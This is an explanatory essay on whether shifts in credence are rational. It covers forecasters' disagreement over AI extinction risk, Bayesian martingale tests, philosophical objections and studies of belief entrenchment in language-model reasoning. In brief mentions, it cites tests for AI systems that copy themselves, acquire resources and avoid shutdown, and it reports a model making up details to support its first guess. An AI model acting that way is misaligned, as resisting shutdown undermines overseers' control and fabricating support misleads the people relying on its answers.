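The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether arguments alone can change credences about AI. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

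*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The "most puzzling scientific question" that *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) raises is the participants' failure to converge after exchanging millions of words.

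Critics suspected that the participants hadn't engaged enough or hadn't heard the best arguments. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 skeptics, who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

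Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum, and every two weeks they had a call with someone from the other group in which each had to summarise the other's view. Rosenberg and colleagues recorded everyone's credence that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

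| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six concerned participants lowered their credence and none raised it. Three of the six attributed the change to policy responses to AI, which were unrelated to the debate. One of them said that important people were taking the risk more seriously than he or she had expected, even though those expectations were "fairly high". Among the skeptics, five raised their credence and four lowered it, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the lack of movement, because both groups could describe the other's best arguments by the end.

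The participants also looked for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would reduce the disagreement between the two groups. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

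### Whether so little movement is too little

Two months is a short time for a question about 2100. Someone at 25% should expect the squares of their belief changes to add up to 0.1875 over the 77 years until the question resolves. If evidence arrived evenly over that period, eight weeks would account for about 1/500 of that total, and the typical change would be two percentage points. The concerned group's median fell by five points. Evidence about AI may well arrive faster in the next decade than later, but these figures don't show that the group moved too little.

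Small updates are also correct if the participants already knew the arguments. The skeptics had already spent months in the tournament, and the concerned participants knew the subject well. People should not update again on an argument they have already taken into account, however well somebody restates it.

The timing of the forecasts allows a rough check on Carlsmith's prediction. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, just before the participants made their first forecasts, and many people found it strikingly better than earlier models. Yet the median skeptic was still at 0.10%, and the concerned group became less worried over the next two months. This shows that better AI doesn't always make people more worried. But the groups were small, and the organisers had chosen the skeptics for their low estimates, so the pattern Carlsmith predicted could still hold in other people.

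The remaining disagreement does mean that at least one group's credences were badly off. The test can't identify which, since both may have updated consistently from different starting points. A skeptic at 0.12% can assign at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching the concerned group's 20%, while a concerned person at 20% can assign up to an 80% chance to falling to 0.12%. If many skeptics eventually reach 20%, they will have to admit that something very surprising happened or that their earlier number was too low.

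The check that exposed the 5% in Carlsmith's report also applies to the skeptics. Their median credence that AI would surpass humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%. Dividing their 0.12% median for existential catastrophe by 0.9 gives 0.13%, a rough figure because the two medians may come from different people. The typical skeptic therefore seems to expect such systems and to be more than 99.8% sure that they won't cause an existential catastrophe this century.

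The skeptics were this confident because they thought that killing everyone would be very hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that 2100 was too soon. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. A skeptic with these views could see a very capable system built without becoming much more afraid of extinction by 2100.

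But the skeptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments and say that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. That is consistent only if their current forecasts already account for the chance of seeing one. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a consistent skeptic whose forecast is 1%. She sees a 20% chance of a result that would raise her forecast to 3.37%, and without that result she would lower it to 0.41%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1%.

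### Surprising progress and hindsight

People may also lag because they underestimate how fast AI will improve. In the tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Although the superforecasters were further off on this question, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed equally well overall on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

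A wrong forecast doesn't show that the forecaster updates too slowly. Showing that would require a long series of dated forecasts in which the same people repeatedly revise their estimates in the same direction. One event that surprised everybody is also closer to one observation than to 169 independent ones. And underestimating progress need not mean underestimating risk. In the adversarial collaboration, many milestones in AI capability had little bearing on either group's credence in a catastrophe, so a skeptic could be astonished by the mathematics result and reasonably leave her estimate of the risk unchanged.

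Hindsight can make a reasonable update look late. Suppose the analyst gives a 50% chance to a major advance next year. She will put the risk of catastrophe at 18% if it comes and 2% if it doesn't, so her estimate now is 10%. The advance comes, and she correctly moves to 18%. A year later, the advance seems to have been inevitable, and she wrongly remembers having been 90% sure of it. She then calculates that her earlier estimate should have been 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 2% = 16.4%, and wrongly concludes that she was too slow to update.

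A run of updates in one direction can mislead in the same way. Another reader of the essay pointed to a debate among economists about market expectations of interest rates, which seem from charts to be wrong in a predictable direction. He argued that a Bayesian learning about a slow-moving trend can produce this pattern, because she would have allowed for the trend going either way, but the record shows only the way it went. This defence works only if she was uncertain about the trend. It doesn't apply to someone who wrote down that rapid progress was nearly certain and then became alarmed when it happened.

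### How steady beliefs can produce visible reversals

If considered credences barely move, the reversals people notice in AI strategy must come partly from somewhere else. Different people may be speaking. Suppose ten people have fixed views on whether publishing capability tests helps, with five at 70% and five at 30%.

| Who writes about it | Average of the writers | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|
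| Spring: four supporters, one opponent | 62% | 50% |
| Autumn: one supporter, four opponents | 38% | 50% |

Someone who follows the debate through its loudest voices will see opinion reverse between spring and autumn, even though none of the ten people has changed their credence. If the pattern continues, the writers' average will soon have crossed between 40% and 60% eight times. If that average were one person's credence, this would be enough to reject rational updating at the 5% level.

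Newcomers can have the same effect even if everyone speaks. Suppose a field has six people at 70% and four at 30%, for an average of 54%. If three more people at 70% and seven more at 30% join, the average falls to 48%, and the field has turned against publishing without anyone changing their mind. To avoid this error, an investigator has to follow the same people over time, as the adversarial collaboration did.

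A single person's view can also seem to change when her evidence hasn't. Carlsmith reports that his own worry varies from day to day, and relays Grace's suggestion that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which considerations they are thinking about. This might explain some reversals without making them rational. A third reader calculated that a Bayesian has less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times, and Carlsmith agreed.

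Recommendations can reverse while the credence that people usually report stays the same. Suppose the analyst puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI development continues as it is. She thinks a pause would lower it to 15% if every leading country joined, but raise it to 22% if only some did, because the least careful developers would gain ground. If she gives full participation a 30% chance, the expected risk with a pause is 19.9%, so she favours a pause. If bad news from a summit lowers that chance to 28%, the expected risk rises to 20.04%, so she opposes it. Her credence in full participation fell by two points while her 20% estimate stayed the same, so someone who tracks only that estimate won't see why she reversed.

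One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Someone who agrees could move from one estimate to the other without changing any of their recommendations.

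## Whether the test applies to learning from arguments

All three readings treat an argument as evidence, like a poll result or a card from a deck, but an argument may contain no new fact. When the analyst's colleague pointed out that governments can hardly regulate a danger they know nothing about, she already knew this, and she also knew that governments read what companies publish. She had never connected the two. An ideal Bayesian would already have done so, so the colleague's remark would not have changed its beliefs.

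The excess movement test depends on the martingale rule. The usual derivation of that rule assumes a person who sees every logical consequence of her beliefs and has a complete list of possibilities from the start. People who learn from arguments meet neither condition, which is a problem for the test. Philosophers have also asked whether someone must follow the rule if she distrusts her own future judgment or can't tell what her evidence supports.

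### Learning by reasoning

Anyone can work out the 87,653rd digit of π by calculation, without observing anything. Yet the laws of probability require an ideal reasoner to be at least as sure of any mathematical truth as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. They therefore don't allow for someone who sensibly gives a 10% chance to the digit being a 7 and changes her mind after calculating it.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a standard for such a person. They treat her credence in a claim as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and imagine computer programs that trade with her at those prices. She is a logical inductor if no program that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from her while risking only a limited sum. They prove that an algorithm can meet this standard.

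The analyst's credences must therefore settle down. Suppose her credence that publishing helps kept swinging forever between 40% and 60%. A trader could buy a share at 40 cents, sell it at 60 cents, and repeat. Each round earns 20 cents, and the trader never risks more than the first 40 cents, so endless swings would mean endless profits. (The full proof adds some precautions. For example, the trader must never hold more than one share, because buying 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would mean taking ever larger risks.) The trader makes this money without ever learning whether publishing helps, so the result also covers questions that are never answered.

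The same trade earns nothing on average against a Bayesian, which limits the swings in her beliefs much as the crossing bound does. Against a logical inductor, the trader's profit only has to be finite, which allows any finite number of swings.

Two other theorems confirm that the standard sets no usable limit on early reversals. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing a logical inductor's credences on finitely many days, in any way, leaves it a logical inductor. They give the example of setting every credence to zero on the 23rd day. By the same theorem, its credence in publishing could alternate between 10% and 90% for the first thousand days. They also show that no program can calculate, for every provable claim, a date after which the credence will stay close to 1. With such a program, one could find out whether any given claim is provable by checking its credence after that date,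 and no general method can do this. So an investigator can't work out how long to wait before a reversal becomes suspicious.

A reasoner's verdict can keep changing even if their credence converges. For example, their credence could go from 60% to 45%, then 53%, then 48%, and converge on 50% in ever smaller swings while still crossing it forever.

The martingale rule does hold approximately for logical inductors. Over a long series of questions that follow a pattern a fast program could generate, the gap between a logical inductor's current credence on each new question and the credence it expects to have later shrinks towards zero. The rule therefore suits experienced reasoners. Someone on her first deliberation ladder may not expect another rung, but by her hundredth ladder she should have noticed the pattern.

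Garrabrant and colleagues compare this kind of learning to the way the mathematician G. H. Hardy begins to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones. The analyst could similarly learn how often striking arguments about AI strategy hold up, and apply that rate to the next one before she has worked through it. Hardy could check Ramanujan's claims by proving them, and she has no comparable way to check these arguments. But she can count how often such arguments later stopped persuading her, and she needs only a record of her own views to do so.

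### Unforeseen possibilities

Before the analyst read that published results contribute to a race, she hadn't thought of the possibility, so she had no credence in it, not even a low one, for the argument to change. Philosophers and economists call this kind of learning awareness growth.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it in 2013, which they named reverse Bayesianism. A person makes room for a new possibility by shrinking her old credences in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, write it as

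P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where A and B are basic possibilities that exclude each other, P is her credence before the discovery and P⁺ is her credence after it.

Suppose the analyst at first thinks one of two effects will dominate. She gives 60% to publishing mainly informing governments, which would help, and 40% to it mainly showing others what to build, which would do harm. Then she thinks of the race and gives it 25%. The rule shrinks her old credences to 45% and 30%, so she now thinks publishing would probably do harm. Next she thinks of rivals using the results to agree on limits and gives that 25% too, which brings her credence that publishing helps back up to 59%.

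The rule doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility should get. If she gave 90% to each one, her credence that publishing helps would go from 60% to 6%, then to 91%, then to 9%, and would keep swinging as long as people kept thinking of new effects on alternating sides. She would obey reverse Bayesianism at every step, and her total movement would have no limit.

Steele and Stefánsson think the rule is also wrong in many cases, because a new possibility can change the ratio between the probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. Just thinking of this makes an affair less probable relative to a warm friendship. Something similar would happen if the analyst realised that companies can publish their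 scores without their methods, and thought that most would. Publishing would then seem less likely to show others what to build, relative to its chance of informing governments, although she had already listed both effects.

A defender of the rule could divide this into two steps, in which the reasoner first adds the new distinction with all ratios unchanged and then learns something about companies. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, since nothing happens between the steps to prompt the second. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but argues that we need an account of how awareness changes before we can state any rule for extending beliefs to the new possibilities. Other economists have loosened the rule in ways that permit even more movement. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of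 the old possibilities, and Schipper (2025) allows someone who was slightly unsure of her old credences to abandon them.

A different proposal is to reserve some probability in advance for possibilities one hasn't thought of. Steele and Stefánsson list several versions of this catch-all, including one by the philosopher Patrick Maher, who gives a positive probability to theories that nobody has formulated yet. Their own model omits the catch-all because they want to represent only the possibilities the person is aware of.

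A catch-all would make the analyst's credence much steadier. Suppose she gives 30% to informing governments, 20% to showing others what to build and 50% to effects she hasn't thought of, which she thinks are equally likely to help or harm. Her credence that publishing helps is then 30% + 25% = 55%. When she thinks of the race, she takes 10 points for it from the 50%, which leaves 40% for unknown effects and lowers her credence to 30% + 20% = 50%. A helpful effect of the same size would have raised it to 60%. As long as the two discoveries were equally likely, the average is still 55% and the martingale rule holds. The model of ten considerations in random order used a catch-all of this kind, with the number of missing considerations known.

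### When the sign is indeterminate

The 50% reserve and its even split were both convenient guesses. Anthony DiGiovanni thinks no such guess is justified. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues from three premises. First, to prefer one action to another out of impartial concern for everyone, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to weigh all the consequences, would rate it higher. Second, she has no such grounds if she understands the consequences too coarsely. Third, everyone understands the consequences of their actions too coarsely, because those consequences extend across the whole future and many have not occurred to anyone. He concludes that impartial concern gives nobody a reason to choose one action over another, though other values, such as honesty and compassion, still can.

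Part of his evidence is that people who try to do the most good keep discovering considerations that change whether an intervention seems good or bad. He infers that more such considerations remain undiscovered. On his account, the analyst should work out the expected value of publishing under every reasonable way of filling in the details she lacks. If publishing is better than not publishing under some of them and worse under others, she can't compare the two options. In an earlier post, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that all strategies are incomparable in this way.

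He has two objections to the analyst's even split. The first is that a new discovery would change her beliefs about the remaining unknowns and so break the symmetry. This is unconvincing, because seeing how a coin lands also breaks a symmetry, and 50% is still the right credence before the toss. The second, that the split is arbitrary, is harder to answer. She has no evidence for 50-50 over 60-40, and the effects people have discovered so far are a poor guide to the rest, because people may be more likely to think of possibilities that interest them.

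Critics have attacked each premise. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that unawareness is no more fundamental a challenge than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases we lack information and have to weigh possibilities. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are weighing. Another objection is that people are unaware of many things when they make everyday decisions, yet nobody calls them clueless about those decisions. He replies that everyday comparisons usually have the same result however one fills in the missing details, but comparisons of effects on the whole future do not. A reader commenting on *Cluelessness* cites the philosopher Adam Elga's case that credences should always be precise numbers, which would block the argument at an early step if it is right.

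The Forum also held a competition for replies. One entry, *My soft critique of the unawareness argument, in a nutshell*, objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess, and that in at least some contrived situations a person can be justified in thinking an action does good. Another, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, reads the first premise as a claim about what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, which we can sometimes infer without weighing the consequences ourselves.

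These replies weaken the sweeping conclusion more than they do a modest version of it. Even if some actions clearly do good, an analyst who has reversed her view on publishing four times has reason to doubt that she knows whether it does more good than harm.

### When credence is a range

If DiGiovanni is right, the analyst may have no single credence that publishing helps, only a range such as 40% to 60%, and so no verdict to reverse. But if people keep pressing her for a number, she might say 40% in the spring and 60% in the autumn. After eight such changes she would fail the crossing test, although her view had stayed the same. The trader who buys low and sells high couldn't profit from her as long as she bought shares only below 40 cents and sold them only above 60. If she acted on each number as she gave it, she would lose money as surely as someone whose credence really swung.

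The usual model of a range is a set of precise credences that a person could reasonably hold, each updated by Bayes' rule. Each credence then obeys the martingale rule, judged by its own probabilities, but the ends of the range may not. Suppose the analyst is at exactly 50% and is about to hear the verdict of a source that is right with a probability between 10% and 90%, but she has no idea where in that range. If the source says publishing helps, her credence should equal the source's reliability, which is anywhere from 10% to 90%. If the source says publishing harms, her credence should equal one minus the reliability, which gives the same range.

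So she knows in advance that, whatever she hears, her view will spread from 50% to a range of 10% to 90%, which philosophers call dilation. The upper end is certain to rise by 40 points, which would be a flagrant violation if it were her credence. But she has made no mistake, because her expected credence stays at 50% on any given assumption about how reliable the source is. If it is right 70% of the time, for instance, she moves to either 70% or 30%, with equal chances. An ingenious argument that she can't assess could affect her in the same way, and she would be wrong to report the upper end after one argument and the lower end after the next.

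### Distrust of one's future self

Someone can also know exactly what she will think later and have good reason to ignore it. In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle he called Reflection, which rules this out:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Here Cr₀ is a person's credence now and Cr₁ is her credence at some later time. Conditional on her later giving A a probability of r, her credence in A now should be r. Her present credence therefore equals the average credence she expects to have later, as the martingale rule requires.

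Spohn (2023) writes that the principle is well known to hold only under restrictions. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six types. In one counterexample, from David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms, but you shouldn't be 99% sure of that now. In another, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget it and think there is only a 10% chance that you had spaghetti that evening.

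An example by Maher is closer to the analyst's situation. Your friend Persi, a magician, is so eloquent that he can convince you he knows how a fair coin landed. You think there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 10% chance that he is guessing. If you learn that he is going to make you certain of heads, your credence in heads should now be 95%, because he is right whenever he knows and half the time when he guesses.

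Briggs corrects the principle by subtracting the expected error:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which a person expects r to exceed what her evidence will then support. For Persi's audience, D is 0.05. Suppose the analyst is at 50% and knows that the advocate with three chosen points will persuade her to move to 90%, when the speech should move her only to 54%. Then D is 0.36, and foreseeing the speech should move her to 54% at most. If the speech would have persuaded her just as easily whether publishing helped or harmed, D is 0.40 and she should stay at 50%.

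Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument like the earlier one about the dollar ticket, in which a person whose present credence ignores a change she foresees loses money. Briggs agrees that she would lose, but argues that this sure loss shows self-doubt rather than incoherence. Similarly, a person who believes that she holds contradictory beliefs does not contradict herself by believing this, and she may have good evidence for it. Van Fraassen (1995) later responded to his critics with a version of the principle that does not rely on betting arguments and also covers vague opinions.

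Reflection still applies to anyone who is certain that she will update correctly on true evidence. Briggs uses an example by Luc Bovens, in which a scientist at a small-town university believes she has made a breakthrough. The scientist knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. Briggs accepts that the scientist should lose confidence before any contrary evidence has arrived, though this may seem odd.

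A strategist with a brilliant new objection to an intervention may be in the scientist's position or in that of Persi's audience. She should be less confident today if people in her field usually find sound replies to such objections within a few months. But if they usually find eloquent replies whether or not the objection is sound, she has no reason to change her mind now just because they will persuade her later. Sometimes she can't tell which is the case. Similarly, an analyst about to join a company where almost everyone comes to oppose publishing might expect the job to educate her, corrupt her or do some of both. Only the education would give her reason to adopt her future colleagues' view in advance.

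In *Reflections on Reflection*, Green and Hitchcock (1994) imagine someone with a milder kind of self-doubt. Their "Rational Joe" knows he makes mistakes but expects to overrate his evidence as much as he underrates it, so his expected future credence equals his present one. His mistakes still add excess movement, because each error and its later correction count as movement without reducing his uncertainty.

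### Ambiguous evidence

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst challenges the rule itself. He argues that someone who trusts her future judgment and responds perfectly to her evidence can still foresee which way her opinions will move. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critical essay on LessWrong, reproduces one of his examples. A person is undecided about two political claims and thinks there is a 50% chance that they are either both true or both false. He knows that he is about to become opinionated, and that almost everyone who does either accepts both claims or rejects both. So he can expect to become more confident that the claims are either both true or both false.

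Dorst thinks such a shift, which many people would put down to bias, can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is reasonable to be unsure what it is reasonable to think. He explains in *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* that Reflection is a theorem in every standard Bayesian model. He drops the assumption that a person's evidence always sorts the possible situations into separate groups and that she knows which group she is in. The earlier picture of a study sorting 1,000 situations into two groups depended on this assumption. He keeps the weaker requirement that evidence must have value, so that a person can expect to decide at least as well after learning it as before. He proves that, given this requirement, predictable polarization can be rational if and only if the evidence is ambiguous.

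His main source of ambiguity is searching one's mind for something. Finding it settles the matter, but finding nothing can be hard to interpret. Suppose the analyst is looking for a flaw in the case against publishing. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the case has a flaw and, if it does, a 50% chance that she will find it.

| Situation | Chance | Credence in a flaw, clear evidence | Credence in a flaw, ambiguous evidence |
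|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a flaw | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| She misses a flaw | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| There is no flaw | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| **Average** | | **50%** | **58%** |

With clear evidence, a failed search looks the same whether or not there is a flaw, and her average credence that there is one stays at 50%. With ambiguous evidence, missing a flaw leaves her with a faint sense that something is wrong. That sense supports a 67% credence that there is a flaw, but she can't be sure whether she really has it or is imagining it. Her expected credence is then 58%, so she can foresee an 8-point rise. The search is still worth making, because it would let her bet correctly at even odds on whether there is a flaw in all three situations, while before it she could only guess.

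The example also reveals a weakness in the reasoning, which works only if she can't tell exactly what her credence is or whether it is the right one. Only a missed flaw leads to a credence of 67%, so if she noticed that her credence was 67%, she could conclude that there must be a flaw. People often can't tell, but whether this makes the drift rational is open to dispute. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* calls Dorst's mechanism only "supposed". Dorst reports an experiment in which searches of this kind did polarize people, and simulations in which they produced confirmation bias and more extreme opinions in groups. These results support his account of how people polarize, but the claim that it is rational to do so still depends on his model of ambiguity.

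His mechanism explains entrenchment better than repeated reversals. Confirmation bias moves people further towards the side they already favour, which gives negative excess movement. To produce reversals, the ambiguity would have to favour each side in turn, as it might if the analyst looked for flaws in the case against publishing one week and in the case for it the next.

### What survives of the test

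People with some experience should still follow the martingale rule when they learn from arguments, but exceeding the numerical cutoffs no longer proves that someone is irrational. An analyst can't foresee the content of the next argument, but she can still assign a probability to it reversing her verdict, and that probability has to be consistent with her present credence.

Unforeseen possibilities excuse a reversal only if the person didn't suspect there was more to discover. The analyst can plausibly say this about her first reversal, but by the fourth she should be reserving some probability for unknown effects. Once she does, the movement budget and the crossing bound both apply again. Since nobody knows how much to reserve, a failed test would show that she reserved too little, but not that she misjudged any particular argument.

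With a range, there is no single amount of movement, but the crossing bound still works if the investigator counts a crossing only when the whole range moves from at or below 40% to at or above 60%, or back. Every precise credence in the range then makes the same crossing, and the chance of that crossing is at most 2/3 under each of them, so eight crossings are still enough to reject.

The test still works on a finished record even if the analyst distrusted her future self. If she foresees that a speech will take her from 50% to 90%, and that she will later fall back to 54%, she is right to stay at 50% today. Her record will still show excess movement of 0.29, and it should, because the jump to 90% is a mistake even though she foresaw it.

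Dorst's objection is the hardest to limit, because it would let a perfect reasoner break the rule the proof depends on. If he is right, a small average excess in pooled data, especially a negative one, is no longer evidence of irrationality. A large positive excess is harder to explain this way, because the evidence would have to be ambiguous in whichever direction led back towards 50%.

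## What the tests find in language models' reasoning

It is hard to record how argument alone changes a person's mind. Someone who reads an essay on Monday and reports a new credence on Friday has usually heard some news in between, and she remembers her last answer. The effect of argument is easier to isolate in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Many of them write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before the final answer. The model receives no new facts while writing it, so only reasoning can change the credence it expresses along the way. Researchers can save every step and ask the same question again without showing the model its earlier answers.

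Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers and tested whether it helped predict the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models. Most of the studies below don't depend on that conclusion, because they only track the credence that the model's words or choices express.

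### Reasoning without new evidence

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, collected many chains of thought and fitted a line that predicts each change in credence from the credence just before it:

change in credence = M × prior credence + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score of He and colleagues. For a Bayesian it is zero on average, because her expected change in credence is zero whatever her current credence is. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which they call belief entrenchment.

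Suppose M is 0.1 and the line predicts no change at 50%. A model with a belief of 80% will rise by 0.1 × 30 = 3 points in the next step, on average, and will reach 98% after five steps. Its expected excess movement in the first step is (2 × 0.8 − 1) × (0.80 − 0.83) = −0.018, so the excess movement test detects the same fault.

The two tests can also give conflicting results. If the line instead predicts no change at 20%, a model at 40% will drift up towards 50%. This counts as positive excess movement, even though the slope is still positive. A model whose credence rises by 5 points at every step, wherever it starts, has a slope of zero but still breaks the martingale rule.

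He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick) on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The value questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For paper review, the model read a paper's abstract and reviews and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept it. Each model worked with no extra instruction, with an instruction to doubt its own opinion, and with an instruction to argue only for what it already believed. Six models, three kinds of question and three conditions made 54 chain-of-thought settings, all of which He and colleagues repeated with a debate between two copies of the model.

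| Questions | Chain of thought: positive slopes | Chain of thought: average slope | Debate: positive slopes | Debate: average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 6 of 18 | −0.010 |
| Value questions | 18 of 18 | 0.103 | 17 of 18 | 0.072 |
| Paper review | 15 of 18 | 0.086 | 18 of 18 | 0.143 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive, 48 of them significantly. The published average of 0.086 for paper review seems to ignore minus signs. With the signs included, the 18 slopes average 0.057. All three negative slopes come from models told to argue only for their existing belief. That instruction should have produced the most entrenchment, and in forecasting it did raise the slope for five of the six models. Its failure to do so in paper review suggests that the score there also measured something other than entrenchment.

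The pattern was weaker in debate, where only 15 of the 54 slopes were significantly positive, none of them in forecasting. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, although in paper review the slopes were larger with debate than without it. A debate turn may contain more argument than a chain-of-thought step, so the two columns of averages are not strictly comparable.

Entrenchment went along with worse forecasts. He and colleagues use a Brier score half the size of the one described earlier, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In the forecasting settings with chain of thought, a slope of zero corresponded to a score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to a score worse than 0.25. The association remained when they controlled for possible confounders such as the model and the prompt. This doesn't prove that entrenchment causes the errors, because something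 else that makes a model reason badly could produce both. They could not demonstrate the link in paper review, which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example of a model becoming more confident in a wrong answer as it reasons. The model, a small one from OpenAI, began with "maybe in 2005" and later became fairly confident in that year. In such cases, models sometimes made up details that supported their first guess.

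### How a judge reads credences from text

He and colleagues got their credences from another model, mainly GPT-4o, as a judge. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters, who rated about 20 problems each, and at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models. The researchers instructed the judge to give its own probability, as an independent observer, after each step. The credences therefore describe how far the reasoning would convince a reader, which may differ from the credence of the model doing the reasoning.

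The judge also sees the whole chain at once and fills in all the credences in one reply, so later steps may influence its earlier ratings even though it is told to consider only the steps so far. Suppose a rational reasoner starts at 50% and is equally likely to finish at 90% or 10%. A judge that has seen the ending might put the start at 55% in the first case and 45% in the second. The higher starting credence then precedes a rise and the lower one a fall, which produces a positive slope even though the reasoner made no mistake. Agreement among the raters doesn't rule this out, because they all followed the same procedure.

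Researchers can avoid using a judge by interrupting the reasoning after each step and reading the model's own probability for an answer, as *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) does for multiple-choice questions. That study tracks the answer the model eventually gives, but a martingale test would have to track an answer chosen in advance, because the probability of the final answer tends to rise even for a Bayesian.

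### Reasoning with a few noisy results

Akke and colleagues studied newer models in a task where they do receive new evidence. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 chose experiments from seven datasets on proteins, chemical reactions, solar-cell materials and similar subjects. One dataset contains 1,728 recipes for a reaction, each combining a base, a ligand, a solvent, a concentration and a temperature. In each of ten rounds, the model chose five recipes and then saw their results.

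After each round, Akke and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to estimate, from the model's reasoning, the probability the model gave to each option, such as a particular solvent, being part of the best recipe. They did this for 13,484 passages of reasoning from six of the datasets. They also varied how much the model could use its background knowledge. One version of the prompt named the real chemicals, another replaced the names with labels but usually kept the chemical properties, and a third disguised the whole problem as a choice among things like cars, trees and birds.

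Their correction deals with random errors in the judge's readings, which distort the slope as well as excess movement. If a credence stays at 50% and the judge misreads it as 55%, the next reading will probably be lower. High readings then tend to come before falls, and the slope comes out negative even though nothing changed. For a rational reasoner, the measured slope tends towards

−s² / (V + s²)

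where s² is the variance of the errors and V is the variance of the true credences in the collection. With typical errors of 5 points and credences that typically lie 25 points from their average, the false slope is −0.0025/0.065 = −0.038. That is as large as the average slope that He and colleagues found in forecasting, with the opposite sign.

Akke and colleagues remove this bias by bringing in an earlier reading:

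corrected slope = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

Here bₜ is the reading in round t, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The judge's error in round t − 1 does not appear in the later readings, so it can't create a false link with the next change.

The excess movement test estimates noise from pairs of consecutive changes. If one reading is 5 points too high, the change before it is 5 points too large and the change after it is 5 points too small. For a rational reasoner, the product of two consecutive changes therefore averages −s², where s² is the variance of the noise in a reading. Multiplying that average by −2 gives 2s², the amount that noise adds to measured movement at each step. The test subtracts this amount.

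Both corrections were checked on 300 simulated campaigns by a rational agent with noisy readings. Before correction, the agent's slope was −0.035 and its excess movement was +0.024 per step, so it seemed to overreact. After correction, the figures were +0.002 and −0.001, neither clearly different from zero.

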